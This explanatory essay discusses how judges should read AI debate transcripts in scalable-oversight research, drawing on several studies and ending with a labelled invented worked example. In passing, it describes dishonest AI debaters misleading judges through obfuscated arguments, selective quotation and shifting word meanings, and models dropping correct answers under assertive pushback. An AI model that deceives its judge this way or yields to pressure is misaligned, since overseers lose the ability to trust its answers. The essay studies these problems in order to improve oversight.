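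Faulty answer keys can also distort the results. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, judges appeared to endorse 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and Nakasako traced much of this to unclear instructions and bad tests, and a later automated review flagged faults in 646 of the 1,140 problems. One problem asked for a series of dates including the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, so a reasonable verdict counted as an error.

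These explanations are plausible, but most of the experiments differ in several ways at once. The people judging COVID-19 claims could question advisers who had reference sources, while those judging claims about supersonic aircraft read fixed debates of at most 600 words. The debaters, topics and participants also differed, so comparing the two results cannot show which difference mattered. Elasky and colleagues provide more informative evidence because they replaced the judge and kept the same transcripts, but they tested only one family of models on one kind of task.

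## How should a judge read a debate transcript?

Debate protocols give judges two different jobs. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the judge rules on one small claim at the end, and the rules turn that ruling into a win or a loss. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge read everything both sides wrote and then decided whether a whole program was correct. Habits from one job can cause mistakes in the other. A judge might let a general impression of the debate override a clear answer to the final claim, or treat one refuted detail as settling a free-form debate.

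### Ruling on the last sub-claim

In the recursive protocol described by Barnes and colleagues, each round takes up one disputed point from the round before. They illustrate it with a debate about prime numbers. One debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the other objects that there are eight. The next round is about the primes up to 10, where the claim is five and the objection is four. The last round is about the primes between 5 and 10, where the claim is two and the objection is one.

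The judge can settle this by checking the numbers from 6 to 10, of which only 7 is prime. The objection wins the last round and therefore the whole debate, although the judge never counted the primes up to 20. The judge needs the earlier text only to work out what the last claim means. Here "between 5 and 10" would cover two primes if it included 5, but the debater had already said under cross-examination that it did not.

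Under the instructions, the judge decides whether the final claim is more accurate and helpful alone or with the objection added. The judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on, and a debater loses if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled. Barnes and colleagues preferred this to weighing the overall strength of each case because they expected lies to be easier to detect.

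A judge who assumes that at least one debater is honest may be wrong, but the argument for the assumption is that it works for training. If an honest debater usually beats every dishonest strategy, honesty is the best strategy, and it doesn't matter how the judge treats a debate between two liars. However, Barnes and colleagues worried that such a judge might not reward a debater for becoming less dishonest, which could make honesty hard to learn.

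The assumption is much riskier for someone who wants to know whether one particular answer is true, because both debaters may share a mistake. When an audience member raised this problem after a talk by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, he replied that the judge must verify where the evidence comes from and whether the logic is sound, without relying on the debaters to raise every important point (Bowman, 2023, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*).

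A recursive debate can also end early because the debaters have conceded every objection. The instructions then tell the judge to assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that the other claims have no obvious objections. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was not the right way to update. A debater may concede an objection that is probably wrong because challenging it would make the whole debate depend on it. For example, if an honest debater has an 80% chance of defeating an objection but a 90% chance of winning the debate by conceding it, the debater should concede.

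### Weighing a whole exchange

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a free-form alternative in which the judge evaluates the entire argument rather than a single crux. Some questions then take an extremely large amount of work to resolve, and others may be impossible. If neither side makes a complete and convincing case, the judge can leave the debate undecided. This partly protects against obfuscated arguments, since the judge does not have to accept a case just because its flaw is hard to find.

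The update also reports experiments in which the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see. A program compared each quotation with the passage, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that matched. This prevents a debater from inventing quotations, but a debater can still quote one sentence and leave out the next.

Bowman gives similar advice for human judges. A judge might think that one debater was clearer, more cooperative and better at answering objections, and still give each answer a 50% chance because that debater had not shown that its answer must be right. Bowman would accept many unresolved debates if the resolved ones were reliable. But debates may then become very long, because he expects a successful case to be close to a proof.

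Even careful human judges make confident mistakes. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments had months of practice and discussed with the researchers how to judge carefully. Bowman reports that they still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, although they had the option of staying uncertain.

Training can improve how a judge reads debates. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a model judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after it trained on questions with known answers. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the improvement probably came from using the arguments better. Accuracy still fell when one debater was much more skilled than the other. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's, so the experiment did not test how judges handle direct replies.

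### What should a vote reward?

Judges also need to know what they are voting for. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told their judge to determine which debater made the more convincing case and which stance was right. The judge could give only one verdict, even though these questions can have different answers.

One view is that judges should vote for the answer they believe is true. The vote then gives users the information they want. However, it can be a weak training signal. A debater who exposes a lie gains nothing if the lie is irrelevant to the answer, and a judge with a firm opinion may vote the same way whatever the debaters do.

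Barnes and colleagues ask judges to choose the more accurate and helpful answer. This standard works for questions where neither answer is simply true, such as where to go on holiday. It also lets a judge prefer a correct answer that includes an important warning over one that omits it. But "helpful" leaves more room for the judge's own taste.

A third option is to reward whichever argument is still undefeated at the end. Judges in competitive school debates often count an unanswered point as established. This requires less knowledge of the subject, but it favours the last speaker and anyone who makes more points than the opponent has room to answer. Irving and colleagues avoid the second problem with a rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate.

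How a judge reads a transcript should depend on what the verdict is for. A developer training debaters may want to penalize any exposed flaw, because the verdict is meant to change how the debaters argue in future. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be true. If a verdict has to serve both purposes, the judge should record who won under the rules separately from how likely the conclusion is to be true.

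### Speaking last, and arguing against one's own beliefs

Carro and colleagues studied debates about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. They first asked four models for their views and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. The models then debated one another in three turns of about 200 words each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

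In some of the debates, the debaters spoke in sequence, so the second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. There were 290 such debates for each of the six pairings. If order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about 145 of them, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

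Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge was biased towards the second speaker, but their design allows another explanation. Before each of these debates, the first speaker read a description of a judge who disagreed with its views, then chose a side. It often switched to the side this imaginary judge would prefer, leaving the second speaker with the other side. The real judge was told to be objective and did not share the imaginary judge's views. It also chose the same side of a question about 86% of the time, whoever was debating. If the judge agreed with the debaters' original opinions, the second speaker may often have won because it was defending the more popular side.

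The true effect of speaking last could therefore be much smaller than these results suggest. Guarding against it is still sensible, because nobody can answer the final speech. If debaters write their speeches simultaneously, the organisers can show them to the judge in both orders. In a sequential debate, swapping the speeches would put replies before the statements they answer, so the judge can instead mark any new claim in the final speech and give it no credit for having gone unanswered.

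When debaters in the same study wrote simultaneously, each model defended both sides of every question. All four models were more persuasive on the side they had originally believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what their author believed, it rated the arguments against the author's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

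Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and can produce longer, more elaborate accounts, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that an unpopular position needs more justification. The judge may also have shared the debaters' beliefs, and debaters would then have won more often on the side they believed even if they argued it no better. The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether better-looking arguments are more or less likely to be true. It does show that a judge should not infer what a debater believes from how polished the argument is.

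### Giving way to a rebuttal

A judge's response to a rebuttal can depend on how it is presented. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and selected those where another model had chosen a different answer. The original answer was right in about half of these cases. In one setup, a user replied with the other model's full reasoning and asked the first model to reconsider. In the other, the first model saw both answers together and was asked to choose the more accurate one.

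On average, the models adopted the other answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% in the comparison. They gave up a correct answer 45% of the time in conversation and 31% in the comparison. GPT-4o mini instead switched more often in the comparison (46.1%) than in conversation (37.6%).

Abandoning their answers more often did not make the models much less accurate, because they abandoned more wrong answers too. If half of the original answers had been right, these rates would imply a final accuracy of about 61% in conversation and 62% in the comparison. But the rebuttals were other models' ordinary attempts at the questions, and a debater trained to mislead the judge could reduce accuracy more.

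Tone had a larger effect on how often models switched. When the user wrote that the answer should be a particular option and gave no reason, the models adopted it 84.5% of the time and gave up 75.7% of their correct answers. When the user presented the same answer in neutral language, again without a reason, and asked for an assessment, the models adopted it 24.1% of the time. Kim and Khashabi attribute the higher rate to the casual, assertive style. The models may also have taken "should be" as a correction from someone who knew the answer.

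A model judge that gives a provisional verdict and then receives the rebuttal as a new message may defend or abandon its own earlier answer instead of judging the whole debate afresh. It is safer to start a new session and show the judge the complete transcript.

### How consistent are human readers?

Barnes and colleagues found that judges of free-form debates had trouble tracking which questions and objections the debaters had addressed. In many debates, each side ended up repeating its most compelling point. The honest debater also seemed to do worse when they could only attack a persuasive case that the dishonest debater had made first. Barnes and colleagues made these observations while developing the debate rules, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

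In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 graduate-level readers to compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, with different people seeing the two possible orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when all the answers came from the same model. The readers took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison in the easier set and 10.4 minutes in the harder one.

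Different people judged each order, so these figures combine any effect of order with ordinary disagreement. The readers also saw separate answers rather than debates. Still, if two capable people can disagree this often about which of two similar answers is better, one person's verdict on a close debate deserves limited trust.

### A procedure for free-form transcripts

The following steps are for a judge who wants to know how likely a conclusion is to be true. Some are based on experiments and others on logic, but none of the studies discussed here tested the whole procedure.

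1. Write down the conclusion and the premises on each side before deciding who is ahead. Feng and colleagues had model judges write their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. The support is indirect, because criteria are not the same as a list of premises, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong. A written list should also help with the difficulty that Barnes and colleagues' judges had in keeping track of objections.

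2. Mark which premises are linked by imagining each one withdrawn. This step rests on logic, and the marks should be provisional, since both philosophers and the models that Sanayei and colleagues tested had trouble identifying an argument's structure.

3. Look for a premise that several reasons share, including one that the debater never stated. This step also rests on logic. A quick test is to ask where each figure or quotation came from, because two results from the same file may fail together.

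4. Find out whether the rebuttal attacks a premise, an inference or the conclusion. Check also that both sides mean the same thing by the important words. In the iceberg debates, the dishonest debater survived by changing what "displacement" meant, but nobody in those studies measured whether instructing judges to look for such changes helps.

5. Check the claim that the rebuttal depends on, without relying on either speaker's word. A judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments dismissed a real bug that it could have confirmed by tracing three lines of code. Open the file, run the program, or find the quotation and read what surrounds it. If none of this is possible, estimate how likely the claim is, and don't raise the estimate because the speaker sounds certain.

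6. Work out what support remains, using the surviving premises and anything already known about the question. This is arithmetic if the judge is willing to use rough probabilities, though nothing guarantees that the probabilities are good.

7. Do not count an unanswered point as proven. An opponent with 200 words has to leave some points alone, and nobody can reply to the last speech. Silence is some evidence for a point if the opponent was capable, had enough room and would have gained by attacking it. How much weight judges should give it is an open question, even in recursive debates, where Barnes and colleagues distrusted their own rule.

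8. Record a probability for the conclusion, and leave the debate undecided if it doesn't reach a threshold chosen beforehand. If there are several judges, they should do this before they talk to one another. Feng and colleagues found that combining separate verdicts from three models made judging slightly more consistent, whereas having copies of one model discuss the answers made it less consistent in three comparisons out of four.

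These steps take too long for people to follow them for every debate in a large training run. They make more sense for a sample of debates, or for one decision with serious consequences.

### An invented example

The transcript in this example is invented. A published study reports that a tutoring programme raised pupils' exam scores. The researchers have since changed their data-cleaning code to remove duplicate records. The debate is about whether the published result still holds, meaning that the gain remains positive and statistically significant.

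The defending debater says it does, and gives three reasons. Rerunning the analysis after the change produced almost the same gain. The gain also appears in each of the two year groups. The change removed only 40 of the 2,000 records.

The opposing debater replies that the rerun loaded a saved copy of the old data, so the new cleaning program had no effect on the rerun. The defending debater speaks last and says that its opponent has not answered the points about the year groups or the 40 records, so two of its three reasons still stand.

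A judge who lists the premises of this reply will see that both reasons depend on the same premise, that the rerun used the new data. The transcript cites the same output file for the overall gain and for the gains in the two year groups.

| Reason | Premises it needs | Probability that all its premises hold, before the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The overall gain is almost the same | The rerun used the new data (0.75), and the debater interpreted the overall figure correctly (0.8) | 0.6 |
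| Both year groups show a gain | The rerun used the new data (0.75), and the debater interpreted the year-group figures correctly (0.8) | 0.6 |
| The change removed only 40 records | The count is right, and the removed records resemble the rest | 0.3 |

The probabilities are the judge's own estimates. The judge gives the third reason only 0.3 because duplicates may come mostly from one school, and removing them could then change the result. For simplicity, suppose that any one reason establishes the conclusion if all its premises hold, and that the premises are independent. If all three reasons fail, the judge thinks there is still a 50% chance that the result is intact. The judge has decided in advance to accept the conclusion only if its probability is at least 0.8.

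Before the rebuttal, the chance that at least one of the two reasons based on the rerun is good is 0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72. Adding the third reason raises this to

1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.804.

The result is intact in half of the remaining 0.196 of cases, so the probability that the conclusion is true is 0.804 + 0.098, or about 0.90.

The rebuttal attacks a premise, and the judge can check it. The log shows that the rerun loaded a file saved before the researchers changed the cleaning program. The opposing debater is right, and the first two reasons both fail. The third is unanswered, but that does not make it certain. The defending debater gave no evidence that the 40 records resemble the others, so the judge leaves this reason at 0.3. The conclusion now has a probability of

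0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

That is below the threshold, so the judge leaves the debate undecided. The judge would be wrong to conclude that the published result has changed, because a rerun on the old data provides no evidence about the new data.

Now suppose the year-group figures came from a second rerun, done by another researcher on a separate copy of the data. The reasons are then independent. Refuting the first rerun leaves one reason with a 0.6 chance of being good and another with a 0.3 chance, so the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. The probability of the conclusion is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86, and the judge accepts it.

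| Source of the first two reasons | Probability of the conclusion before the rebuttal | After the judge confirms the rebuttal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared rerun | 0.90 | 0.65 | Undecided |
| Two independent reruns | 0.94 | 0.86 | The result is intact |

Before the rebuttal, the two cases looked almost equally strong. The same successful attack then lowered the probability by 0.25 in one and by 0.08 in the other. A judge who believed the defending debater's closing remark would have used the second row when the first was correct.

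If the judge could not open the log, the verdict would depend on how believable the rebuttal was. Suppose the probability that the rerun used the new data was 0.75 before the rebuttal and 0.25 after it. With one shared rerun, the conclusion's probability would then be about 0.73, still below the threshold.

The verdict also depends on the judge's starting estimate. If the judge thought that 80% of such cleaning changes were harmless, the probability after the rebuttal would be 0.86 even with the shared rerun, and the judge would accept the conclusion. Another judge could reasonably disagree with that estimate, so a record of the verdict should include it.

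The debate's rules could produce a different outcome. Under Irving and colleagues' rule, one refuted reason is enough for the defending debater to lose in both versions. A rule that treated unanswered points as established would let it win in both, because its point about the 40 records went unanswered. Neither outcome would show whether the researchers' result still holds, but they could find out by rerunning the analysis with the right file.
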